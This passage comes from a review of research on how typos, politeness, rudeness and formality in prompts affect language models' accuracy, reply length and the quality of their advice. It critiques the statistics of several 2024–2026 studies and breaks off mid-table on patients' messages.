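Results for stronger models conflict. In Mu and colleagues' tests on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice maths questions, scrambled letters lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 74.0% to 57.9%, but GPT-4o's only from 79.5% to 79.1%. They also tested two early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points for o1-mini and 0.8 for o3-mini. This suggests that by early 2025 typos had little effect on stronger models' accuracy.

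Zhu's team found much larger losses on newer models. With errors in 10% of words, they report these average accuracies over four benchmarks:

| Model | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |

Reasoning seems to have made GPT-5.4 more sensitive to typos, but each benchmark had only 100 questions, so part of the gap between the modes with and without reasoning could be due to chance.

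The kind of error may explain why the two studies disagree about GPT-4o. Mu's team had GPT-4o write the typos and told it to keep each question understandable and its content much the same. Zhu and colleagues changed letters mechanically and found that damaged numbers were the main cause of failures on GSM8K. If a swap turns "15" into "51", a model can reason correctly about the altered question and still get the original one wrong. Damaged numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller models they tested also lost 13 to 20 points on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where numbers matter much less.

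Romanou and colleagues found a smaller effect for Claude Opus 4.5, whose score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by about 2% from typos alone. They also looked for the most harmful of several word-level changes, including typos, merged words and extra spaces. Averaged over six benchmarks, that change lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 7.5 for Qwen3 32B. The two commercial models, Claude and GPT-5, had no clear advantage over Qwen3 32B, but typos may not have been the main cause of these drops.

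### Correcting the prompt first

If recovering the intended word is the difficulty, correcting the prompt beforehand should help. Mu's team tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with scrambled letters. In one version, a separate step rewrote the question before the model answered it. In another, a single prompt told the model to correct the errors and answer. These are the accuracies in per cent on three sets of maths problems:

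| Prompt | AQUA | GSM8K | SingleEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 74.0 | 75.7 | 95.7 |
| Scrambled, no correction | 57.9 | 69.1 | 89.2 |
| Corrected in a separate step | 61.0 | 73.8 | 94.7 |
| Corrected and answered together | 53.2 | 69.1 | 83.7 |

Correcting the question in a separate step recovered most of the loss on the two easier sets, but only about a fifth of it on AQUA. Correcting and solving in the same step never helped. GPT-4o also wrote the instructions for the correction step, so a weaker model without that help might gain less. Stronger models have little to gain. For example, o3-mini scored 84.7% on the scrambled AQUA questions, and 84.3% with the full method, which adds an instruction on how to solve the problem.

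An ordinary spellchecker is less reliable. The one they tested treats each word separately and picks the most common dictionary word within two edits. It raised accuracy from 87.0% to 92.1% on one maths set but lowered it from 89.2% to 86.4% on SingleEq. In the misspelled request about the landlord's letter, it would probably correct "secnod" but leave "form" alone, because "form" is a word. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that neither spellchecking nor correction by a model reliably restored accuracy. No corrector can detect a typo that turns "15" into "51" when either number would make sense.

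Correction can also change a spelling that the writer intended. It might change the landlord's name from "Smyth" to "Smith". It would also turn "replace every 'recieve' with 'receive'" into an instruction to replace a word with itself. Accuracy on maths problems is a poor measure of this risk, because few of them depend on an unusual spelling.

A model can respond to an ambiguous typo by guessing what the user meant or by asking. *Jais 3* (2026) describes training data prepared for such cases for an Arabic-centred model. The data consisted of 10,000 prompts containing misspellings with more than one plausible correction, excluding obvious ones such as "teh". A model wrote two replies to each prompt, under instructions to assume the most likely meaning when that was safe and to ask when a wrong guess could make the answer unhelpful. The final instruction-tuning run left out this data but included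 a smaller set based on questions that native speakers had written with misspellings, dialect or false premises.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put errors into legal questions and found that models sometimes comment on typos. A model that notices typos could also take them as a sign of haste and give the exact wording less weight, but we can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether it does.

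## Polite and rude prompts

Adding "please" or an insult to a prompt doesn't change the question, although some typos do, so a model could ignore tone without losing any information it needs to answer. Rude prompts lowered accuracy in one study, raised it in another and made almost no difference in several more. Small question sets explain some of this disagreement, and much of the rest arises because the polite and rude prompts differed in more than politeness.

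### Eight levels of politeness

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote eight prompts each in English, Chinese and Japanese, ranging from very polite (level 8) to abusive (level 1). Native speakers ranked the prompts to check the order. The rudest English prompt included the sentence "Answer this question you scumbag!" In English, the models answered 5,700 questions from MMLU, the broad knowledge test. These are the accuracies in per cent, with the pretrained ("base") version of Llama 2 in the last column:

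| Level | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B chat | Llama 2 70B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (most polite) | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| 7 | 58.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| 6 | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| 5 | 58.1 | 78.2 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 (rudest) | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

The rudest prompt clearly hurt GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2, but GPT-4 did slightly better with it than with the most polite one. GPT-4 scored best at level 4 and worst at level 3, the next level down. With 5,700 questions, that gap of 5.2 points is far too large to be chance, so the wording of those two prompts did matter. But politeness is a poor explanation for the gap, because moving one level changed the score more than going from the most polite prompt to the rudest. Each level had only one prompt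 per language, so the test couldn't separate the effect of politeness from the effects of other differences in wording.

The patterns were different in the other languages. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest at level 2 (52.0%) and lowest at level 1 (44.8%). In Chinese, its score for the most polite prompt was almost as low as for the rudest.

Refusals may account for much of Llama's drop in score at level 1. On the study's task of judging whether sentences were positive or negative, the rudest English prompt often made Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 refuse to answer. A refusal on the knowledge test would normally count as a wrong answer. If the chat model had matched the base model's accuracy on the questions it answered, refusing 44% of all questions would have lowered its score to 28.4%. In that case, the insult would have made the model answer less often without making it reason worse.

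### "Please" against "I order you"

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) made a much smaller change in *Prompting Science Report 1*, beginning each prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered each of the 198 difficult science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each wording.

The researchers counted how many questions a model got right in at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 of its runs. Five of the six comparisons between "please" and "I order you" showed no significant difference. The exception was at the 51-run threshold, where GPT-4o mini's score was 6.6 percentage points higher with "please". GPT-4o's score at that threshold was 4 points higher with the command, but that difference wasn't significant. The researchers didn't adjust for multiple comparisons, so the single significant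 result deserves little weight.

The wording made a large difference on some individual questions. GPT-4o's share of correct answers was 61 percentage points higher with one of the two wordings on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on another. Differences this large over 100 runs can't be random variation between runs, but they went in both directions and nearly cancelled out over the whole set. Switching between the two wordings therefore had much the same effect as switching between two meaningless formats, which also changes many single answers but leaves the average about the same.

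### The 50-question result

A few months later, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) reported in *Mind Your Tone* that rudeness helped. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to write 50 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as maths, science and history, then added prefixes in different tones. One very polite prefix was "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" A very rude one was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Neutral questions had no prefix. All the prompts, including the rude ones, also contained the instruction "Please answer this multiple-choice question".

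GPT-4o answered every version ten times. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) then repeated the test in February 2026 for a longer paper, also called *Mind Your Tone*. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| Tone | 2025 paper | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Polite | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Neutral | 82.2 | 80.4 |
| Rude | 82.8 | 80.6 |
| Very rude | 84.8 | 82.6 |

In the 2025 results, accuracy rises at every step from very polite to very rude, but the total rise is 4 percentage points, equivalent to two questions out of 50.

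Suppose the very rude prefix changed four answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. Accuracy would then rise by (4 − 2)/50, or 4 percentage points. The standard error measures how much this difference would typically vary from one set of 50 questions to another. Scoring each newly right answer as +1, each newly wrong answer as −1 and the other 44 as 0 gives 50 values with a standard deviation of 0.348. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 0.049, or 4.9 points, which is larger than the difference itself. A 95% confidence interval would run from about −6 to +14 points.

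The evidence would still be weak if the rude prefix had corrected two answers and spoiled none, because two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance, like two matching coin tosses. With no spoiled answers, the prefix would need to correct six, a gain of 12 points, for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If 12% of answers change, as in the example of four corrected and two spoiled, an experimenter needs about 580 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

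Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless reported a p-value of 0.0 for the comparison between very polite and very rude prompts, because they treated runs, not questions, as the sample. They ran each tone ten times and compared the overall accuracies with a paired t-test. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed between runs. It answered 40 or 41 of the 50 questions correctly with the very polite prompts and 41 to 43 with the very rude ones. The test therefore gives good evidence that ten more runs on the same questions would again show higher accuracy with the very rude prompts. It gives no evidence about other questions, because rerunning the same ones only reduces the random variation in each answer.

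The 2025 results had small p-values, but the February 2026 results differed substantially. The gap between very rude and very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4. Very polite prompts had scored significantly below neutral ones in 2025 (p = 0.0024), but they scored significantly above them in 2026 (p = 0.023), with the same kind of test and questions. OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name GPT-4o in the meantime, in which case the original finding would have applied only to one version of the model.

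The problem with reruns is even clearer with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. On the 50 questions, it scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones, a difference of four questions. Its scores were identical in all ten runs, so the other nine added nothing to the first. It also scored 90% with very polite prompts, so rudeness itself can't have been what helped.

### More questions, smaller effects

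In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) reused the two prefixes quoted above to test GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects. They asked each question ten times in each tone and averaged the ten answers before comparing tones question by question. This is the right order because the number of questions then determines the margin of error.

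Very rude prompts usually led to slightly lower scores than neutral or very polite ones. Scores were lower in 27 of the 36 comparisons and higher in five. Averaged over models and the two subject areas (sciences and humanities), accuracy was about 1 point lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones. The largest significant drops were on philosophy questions, at 3.1 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Llama. Gemini had no significant differences.

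These results don't establish much of an effect either. The researchers made 54 comparisons within single subjects, and four were significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. In one of the four, models did worse with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. The comparisons behind the 27-to-5 count aren't independent, because they all involve the same rude sentence, so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. Two arbitrary wordings can also produce a gap of about 1 point.

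For their 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar also tested 570 MMLU questions, ten from each of 57 subjects, and added flattering and threatening prefixes. In the same year, Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put the 570 questions to the same four models again. They wrote new prefixes and told the models to reason step by step before answering, where the earlier prompts had asked for only a letter. These are the accuracies in per cent for three of the models:

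| Tone | GPT-4o, letter only | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-5 nano, letter only | GPT-5 nano, reasoning | Flash Lite, letter only | Flash Lite, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 88.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 | 60.5 | 86.8 |
| Very polite | 81.0 | 88.5 | 80.3 | 86.3 | 72.6 | 86.5 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 88.7 | 81.1 | 86.2 | 73.0 | 87.7 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 86.4 | 70.9 | 88.3 |
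| Rude | 81.0 | 89.0 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 72.5 | 85.3 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 88.2 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 88.7 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 64.2 | 87.0 |

GPT-4o no longer did better with rude prompts. In the letter-only test, the scores for six of the seven tones were within half a point of one another. In the reasoning test, the scores for all seven were within 1.2 points. Neutral prompts had the highest score in one test and the lowest in the other.

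Tone had large effects on the two smaller models in the letter-only test. Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's by 10. For Flash Lite, the researchers this time used a statistical test that compares answers question by question, and the drop was far larger than chance would explain. These effects almost disappeared in the second study, where flattery lowered Flash Lite's score by 1.4 points and threats slightly raised GPT-5 nano's. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best with threats and worst with neutral prompts in the letter-only test, but it scored best with neutral prompts when it reasoned. Since the prefixes and the instruction to reason changed together, we can't tell which of them removed the effects. Either way, a large drop on one set of prompts is weak evidence of how a model responds to flattery or threats in general.

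A question-by-question comparison suggests that one difference in the reasoning test is not due to chance. Flash Lite scored 3 points lower with the rude prefix than with the neutral one. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that it got wrong only with the rude prefix. The 3-point difference implies that it got about eight wrong only with the neutral prefix, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. In about 20 of the 25 cases, Flash Lite took a shortcut and picked a plausible wrong option. With the neutral prefix, it more often rechecked the options at the end.

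However, the shortcuts may come from the rude prefix's instructions rather than its tone. The prefix began "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." A model that follows this instruction will check its work less.

### Quality scores in three languages

Multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a reply explains something. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 prompt-response pairs from Gemini Pro, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Chat and Llama 3. Their prompt set, PLUM, is in English, Hindi and Spanish. In each language, it has 100 prompts in each of five categories: friendly requests ("Could you please help me understand how quantum entanglement works?"), apologetic requests, two kinds of rude prompts and plain commands ("Explain quantum entanglement."). Each model received every prompt three times: with no previous conversation,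 after a polite conversation and after an impolite one.

Each reply's score is the average of eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability, conciseness and the absence of toxic language. None of them tests whether the reply is correct, so a fluent but inaccurate explanation of entanglement could score well.

In English, polite prompts scored no higher on average than plain or rude ones. Plain commands averaged 0.63 across the five models, the two rude categories 0.60 and 0.61, and both polite categories 0.60. The paper's abstract says polite prompts improve average quality by up to 11%, but that figure appears to come from the tone of the earlier conversation. Llama scored 0.639 after a polite conversation and 0.578 after an impolite one, a difference of 10.6%. All five models scored higher in English after a polite conversation than after an impolite one, but for GPT-4o mini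 and Claude the gain was only about 0.01.

The best category also varied by language. In Spanish, every model scored highest with blunt, challenging prompts such as "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?" In Hindi, apologetic and indirect prompts had the highest average. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to Spanish and Hindi conversational norms. That is possible, but their data can't separate the effect of norms from the effects of other differences between the prompts, such as length and sentence structure.

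### Length, content and cost

Tone affects the length of replies more consistently than their accuracy. In the 2024 study, Yin and colleagues also had models summarize 500 news articles per language in two or three sentences. The English summaries scored about the same on standard measures of quality at every level of politeness, but they became shorter as the prompts became less polite. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but not GPT-4, wrote longer summaries again when the prompt was abusive.

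Kumar and Dobariya measured length in output tokens, which is also how AI companies charge for replies. They kept the prefixes to between 18 and 25 words so that the length of the prompt wouldn't affect the comparison. But several prefixes also contained instructions about the reply. The second column of this table lists them, and the other columns give the average number of output tokens:

| Tone | What the prefix also asks for | GPT-4o | GPT-5 nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Flash Lite |
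|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | Nothing about length | 291 | 1,373 | 928 | 1,943 |
| Very polite | Nothing about length | 286 | 1,379 | 895 | 1,979 |
| Polite | A careful reading | 277 | 1,366 | 939 | 2,195 |
| Neutral | A single letter | 270 | 1,216 | 800 | 1,222 |
| Rude | No extra text | 223 | 1,199 | 725 | 1,652 |
| Very rude | No useless commentary | 261 | 1,278 | 798 | 1,822 |
| Threatening | An instant answer | 261 | 1,234 | 942 | 1,605 |

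The four prefixes that ask for a short or fast answer produced shorter replies than the other three in every model, except for threats to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The polite prefix asks for care, and for Flash Lite it produced replies 80% longer than the neutral prefix. Most of the variation in length could therefore come from the instructions in the prefixes rather than their tone. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to test a polite request for brevity ("Please keep your answer very short, thank you") and an insult that doesn't mention length.

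The prefixes also contradicted the system message (a standing instruction that comes before the user's text), which told the models to show their reasoning. None of the models reduced its replies to a single letter on average, so the system message still had considerable influence. One of the researchers' examples suggests that such a conflict can also affect how far a model goes beyond the literal text of a prompt. A business ethics question was missing some text. Flash Lite replied that the answer could not be determined when the question had the rude prefix, but with the neutral prefix it worked out what the missing text probably said and answered correctly. This resembles the difference between a literal and a liberal reading, but it is a single case, and the demand for an immediate answer may have discouraged the longer reasoning that the second reply needed.

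*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* covers whole conversations. The researchers first sorted 30 people who had followed recipes with a chat assistant into four groups by how they wrote. More than half of them, 16 people, were "hyper-efficient" and typed messages like "next". Only one person was "hyper-polite". The researchers then added an impolite profile of their own and had one language model imitate each kind of user while another played the assistant. This produced 18,000 simulated conversations with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives simple averages over the three models, with "facts" standing for the separate pieces of useful information that a grading model counted:

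| User profile | Words per recipe step | Facts per step | Facts per watt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-polite | 64 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Polite and engaged | 47 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Engagement-seeking | 68 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Hyper-efficient | 39 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Impolite | 58 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

Engagement-seeking users, who ask a lot of questions and are moderately polite, got 76% more words from the assistants than hyper-efficient users did, but only about 31% more facts. The assistants also wrote more for impolite users than for polite and engaged ones but included about as many facts, so they used more energy to give the same amount of information.

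Politeness is probably not the main cause of these differences. The simulated users could ask up to two questions at each step, so a curious user would collect more text than one who typed "next", regardless of how politely either one wrote. The paper's abstract also overstates the gap when it says that impolite users got up to 48% fewer facts per watt-hour. For that model, polite and engaged users got 49% more than impolite ones, so impolite users got 33% fewer.

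A separate message of thanks uses extra energy because the model has to reply to it. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (2026) measured the energy Llama 3.1 8B used on a single graphics processor for 10,000 replies to a final "thank you". The average reply used 0.245 watt-hours, enough to run a 5-watt bulb for almost three minutes. The amount varied with the length of the reply and of the conversation before it. Šekrst and Karlić report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of users' "please" and "thank you" at tens of millions a year and called it "money well spent". If his estimate is right, separate messages probably account for most of that cost, because including "please" in a request adds only a token or so.

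### Possible explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why politeness might affect accuracy, but none of the experiments cleanly isolates any of them.

A rude prompt might work better because it states the task directly, while very polite prompts phrase it as a question that a model could take literally. The prefixes in the 50-question study are a poor test of this, because "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" is no more direct than "Please answer the following question". The neutral prompts, which had no prefix, were the most direct, yet in 2025 they scored below the very rude ones. Meincke and colleagues came closest to a real test by comparing a request with an order, and they found no consistent advantage for directness.

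In the 50-question study, all prompts except the neutral ones had extra text before the question. This extra text may have helped GPT-4o in February 2026, since it scored higher with both the very polite and the very rude prompts than with the neutral ones. But on 570 questions with the same kind of prefix, GPT-4o scored highest with no prefix. Kumar and Dobariya kept their prefixes to similar lengths, so prompt length can't explain the differences they found. Another experiment could vary the length of a prefix while keeping its tone the same.

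**Perplexity** measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Dobariya and Kumar cite earlier research suggesting that models do better with low-perplexity prompts, but they didn't measure the perplexity of their own. Their 2025 result may count against the idea, because "Hey gofer, figure this out" is surely a less common way to introduce an exam question than "Please answer the following question". A proper test would use an open model and many prefixes, including predictable insults and unusual courtesies, to see whether accuracy varies with perplexity or politeness.

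**Patterns in training text.** Yin and colleagues suggest that in training text, polite, formal language tends to accompany long explanations, and quarrels also tend to be long. This would explain why the most polite and the rudest prompts produced the longest summaries. They also suggest that very polite prompts lowered scores in Chinese because Chinese exam questions don't contain polite phrases. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them would require checking the training text or training models on altered versions of it.

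Their comparison of two versions of Llama 2 70B is the best evidence on where the sensitivity comes from. Between the most polite and the rudest prompt, the base version lost 3.5 points and the chat version lost 26.7. Without the rudest prompt, the gap between the best and worst politeness levels was 2.5 points for the base version and 6.2 for the chat version. Pretraining therefore accounts for at most a small effect, and the later training made it much larger. As with Gemma 3's style matching, it isn't clear which stage of that training was responsible. The researchers also had to reword the prompts for the base version, which may explain some of the difference.

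Dobariya and Kumar propose that tone switches models between different amounts of reasoning, so a threat might make Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more and make GPT-5 nano spend effort on safety checks. They call this idea speculative. They cite Flash Lite's response times, which varied by up to 40% with tone, but differences in reply length could also explain this. In the second 570-question test, which turned off Gemini's hidden reasoning, threats no longer helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the idea predicts. Threats also no longer hurt GPT-5 nano. The idea doesn't explain this result, because nothing in that test switched off GPT-5 nano's safety checks.

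## Casual and formal wording

An experimenter can make a prompt more polite just by adding "please". Formality is harder to isolate because it depends on a prompt's vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and sometimes spelling.

Changes to a reply's content also matter more than changes to its tone. A chatty answer to a chatty question is harmless, and many users would prefer it, but a medical answer that leaves out a warning sign because the question was chatty could do a lot of harm.

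### How far replies match the prompt's register

The earlier comparison of Gemma 3 models with human speakers measured how much vocabulary a reply reuses. This isn't quite the same as matching register, since a reply can be as casual as the prompt without sharing any words with it.

Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, measured register more directly. They generated 50 fictional users with detailed personalities and habits of conversation, including a preferred level of formality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet played these users in conversations with five models, with ten sessions of five messages for each user. After every reply, it also scored how well the reply suited the user, from 1 to 5, on seven measures. One of these, formality matching, covers casual or formal wording, slang and emoji:

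| Model | Formality matching | Average of all seven measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.04 | 3.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.81 | 3.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.46 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3.34 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.45 | 2.87 |

Averaged over the models, formality matching scored second lowest of the seven measures, just above humour. Rahman and colleagues reviewed five users' conversations and thought the scores agreed well with their own impressions.

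The scores are still weak evidence that models adapt to their users. Models that scored high overall mostly scored high for formality too, so Claude may partly have been rating general quality. A model could also score well without adapting if its usual register suited most of the users. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for people who write prompts for Claude, describes the latest Claude models as "slightly more fluent and colloquial" than earlier ones. A model like that would seem to match a casual user even if it wrote the same way to everyone. A better test would use casual and formal versions of the same prompts and compare how formal the replies are.

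The guide also advises users who still have trouble controlling the format of replies to match the style of their prompt to the style of output they want. This advice concerns layout, not formality or politeness. For example, removing markdown (the symbols that produce headings and bold type) from the prompt can reduce the markdown in the reply. Anthropic says only that a prompt's formatting "might influence" the reply.

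It is safer to tell the model which style to use, because the output often needs a different style from the prompt. Someone who types "hey can you write my landlord a letter about the boiler" probably wants a formal letter. If the model matches the casual style of the request, it should do so in its message to the user, not in the letter.

Style matching is also no evidence of how literally a model interprets a request. A model can answer "Sure, here you go!" and still delete only the paragraph the user named.

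### A drug-discovery agent

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) tested whether the formality of a question affects the quality of an agent's work. The agent, ChatInvent, helps researchers at the drug company AstraZeneca design molecules and plan how to make them. The team wrote 20 questions and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each one at four levels of formality. The most formal version of one question begins "Would you please generate a set of molecular analogs", and the least formal begins "can u gen some similar mols".

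The team used 30 of the 100 questions to check a grading model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, against five human experts. The model then graded the agent's replies to the other 70 for completeness, relevance, clarity and scope.

When the nine failed runs out of 70 were excluded, relevance, clarity and scope were at ceiling at every level of formality. Completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied between 0.67 and 0.77 in no consistent order. With the failed runs included, the most formal questions scored lowest on all four measures, and the researchers' own wording scored second lowest. In five of the failed runs, the agent reached its limit of 25 steps without finishing, and in the other four, the model provider's content filter refused the request. Four of the five unfinished runs came from a single question, which failed at four different levels of formality, so its formality can't have been the cause.

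With only 9 to 15 questions per level, a range of 0.10 is well within what chance would produce. The published grades imply a standard deviation of about 0.31 for a single reply, so the difference between two levels with 12 questions each has a standard error of about 0.13 and would have to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant. The study is good evidence that the original trend was spurious, but it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

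Leaving out the four refusals is harder to justify than leaving out the unfinished runs, because a content filter responds to the text of a request. The questions also weren't strictly paired. The researchers filled in the molecules at random for each question, so the formal and casual versions could ask about different substances, and a filter might block only one of them.

The scope grade comes closest to measuring how literally the agent took its instructions, because it covers doing both too little and too much. However, the experts judged the agent's behaviour against its intended role rather than the user's exact words. They also disagreed about how to apply the grade. Of the same 30 replies, one expert marked a single reply as falling short and another marked 13.

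The study gives no reason to think that casual wording makes an agent less accurate, and casual requests made no significant difference in the email study.

### Formal and casual Javanese

Formal and casual versions of a sentence usually share many words in English, but far fewer in Javanese. A Javanese speaker says *kula* for "me" to a parent or a boss, and *aku* to a friend. The formal register is called Krama and the casual one Ngoko.

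*LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) tests whether models handle both casual and formal registers. Native-speaking professional translators translated the same Indonesian test questions into each register, and other native speakers checked the results. The six tasks include reading comprehension, cultural knowledge, reasoning about causes, and translation. The benchmark also includes formal and casual versions in two related languages, Sundanese and Madurese.

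Every model did better on every task with casual Javanese (Ngoko) than with formal Javanese (Krama). Aji and Cohn attribute this to training data. People seldom write Krama, whereas Ngoko is the everyday variety and is more common in written sources. Most of the Javanese Wikipedia, for example, is in Ngoko. Aji and Cohn found no consistent difference between the registers in Sundanese or Madurese, whose speakers use the formal registers more often, including online.

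This looks like damaged input, because a word the model has rarely seen gives it little information even when spelled correctly. Vocabulary counts support the explanation from training data. About 59% of the distinct words in the formal Javanese texts also appear in the casual ones. The overlap is only about 50% for Madurese, yet models showed no consistent preference between the Madurese registers. A large difference between two registers therefore isn't enough to cause a gap in scores, and the model's familiarity with each register is a plausible missing factor.

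The explanation is still a hypothesis, because Aji and Cohn didn't measure how much of each register was in the models' training data. The Sundanese Wikipedia is also written in a casual register, but casual Sundanese had no consistent advantage.

The finding is also a reason not to assume that models handle careful, respectful language better, since they did worse with Krama, the more polite register. For an English prompt, the equivalent problem would be rare words, which can occur in slang as well as in legal prose.

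### Plain and technical health questions

Casual wording and non-technical wording often go together, but they are different. "When should a doctor next examine the lump in my neck?" is reasonably formal but uses none of the medical vocabulary of "What is the recommended follow-up interval for a benign thyroid nodule?"

*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger recent tests, varied formality separately from "health-literacy signals". High-signal prompts use accurate medical terms and a clear structure, while low-signal ones use everyday words and are more loosely organized. The test used 60 low-risk health questions, on subjects such as vaccination and bone loss. Each question appeared in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial wording, and with high and low signals. Combining these versions with three ways of opening the question and three framings, such as citing an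 official guideline or adding "I know you are not a doctor, but...", produced 4,320 prompts.

The researchers sent all the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-5.4 mini then graded the replies from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. The main measure was how much important information a reply leaves out. On that measure, GPT-5.4 mini gave the same grade as human graders for 82% of a sample of 230 replies and was never more than one point away.

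The models almost never avoided a question or buried the answer in disclaimers. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in the sample. But replies to low-signal prompts left out more key information, gave fewer concrete next steps and did less to help readers judge their situation for themselves.

Among formal English prompts, low-signal wording worsened the main score in all five models, by 0.08 to 0.15 points. Casual style can't explain this small effect, because all the prompts compared were formal. The choice of model mattered more, with Llama's average score over 0.6 points worse than any other model's.

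Damaged input is an unlikely explanation, since the models answered accurately and so had evidently understood the questions. Several others remain:

- A model might infer from everyday words that the writer knows little medicine, and simplify its answer accordingly. This would be writer inference.
- Plain wording might lead to a plain reply through style matching, and plain explanations in the training text may simply contain less detail.
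- Someone who asks about "mast cell degranulation" probably does want the biological mechanism, while someone who asks why they have hives may not. Leaving out the mechanism could then be a legitimate reading of the question.

The third explanation can't justify leaving out next steps, which are at least as useful to a layperson as to an expert. An experimenter could test the first two explanations against each other by keeping the plain wording and adding "I'm a nurse". If the model then included the missing details, the better explanation would be that it infers who the writer is from the wording.

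Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, found no effect of plain language, but they measured consistency rather than completeness. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked whether a treatment worked. A technical question might name "uterine carcinosarcoma" where the plain one said "womb cancer". The researchers compared the conclusions of two replies to the same question, and of two replies to questions that leaned in opposite directions ("Does it work?" and "Does it not work?"). The table shows how often the two conclusions agreed, in per cent:

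| Wording | Same question twice | Opposite framings |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 76.1 | 71.5 |
| Plain | 75.5 | 71.9 |

Plain language did not make the models less consistent or easier to sway. But the study compared answers only within each style, so it would have missed a model that consistently reached one conclusion for technical questions and another for plain ones. The prompt also asked for an answer of about 150 words, so one style could not get a much fuller answer than the other. Every model received the right documents in advance, but Yun and colleagues point out that in a real system, plain wording might cause the search to return different documents.

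The first column is also a useful noise floor. With the wording unchanged, the conclusions still disagreed about a quarter of the time.

### Tone and typos in patients' messages

Wording has more opportunity to affect advice than factual answers, because advice requires the model to judge how serious a case is. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, studied how medically irrelevant details affect such judgements. Gourabathina told MIT News that models are often trained and tested on medical exam questions but then used for quite different tasks, such as judging how severe a case is.

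The researchers used 61 cancer cases, each with a patient's question, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They changed the messages in nine ways. Some changes were mechanical, such as adding typos, extra white space or exclamation marks. For others, Llama 3 8B rewrote the message to sound more uncertain or more "colourful", meaning more dramatic. Four models that are now old (GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model) then gave advice on three points: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, come in for a visit, or have tests or a referral.

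The table gives average changes from the original messages, in percentage points. The first three columns show how much the advice changed, and the last two show how far it moved towards less care:

| Change to the message | Self-care | Visit | Tests or referral | Less care: self-care | Less care: visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
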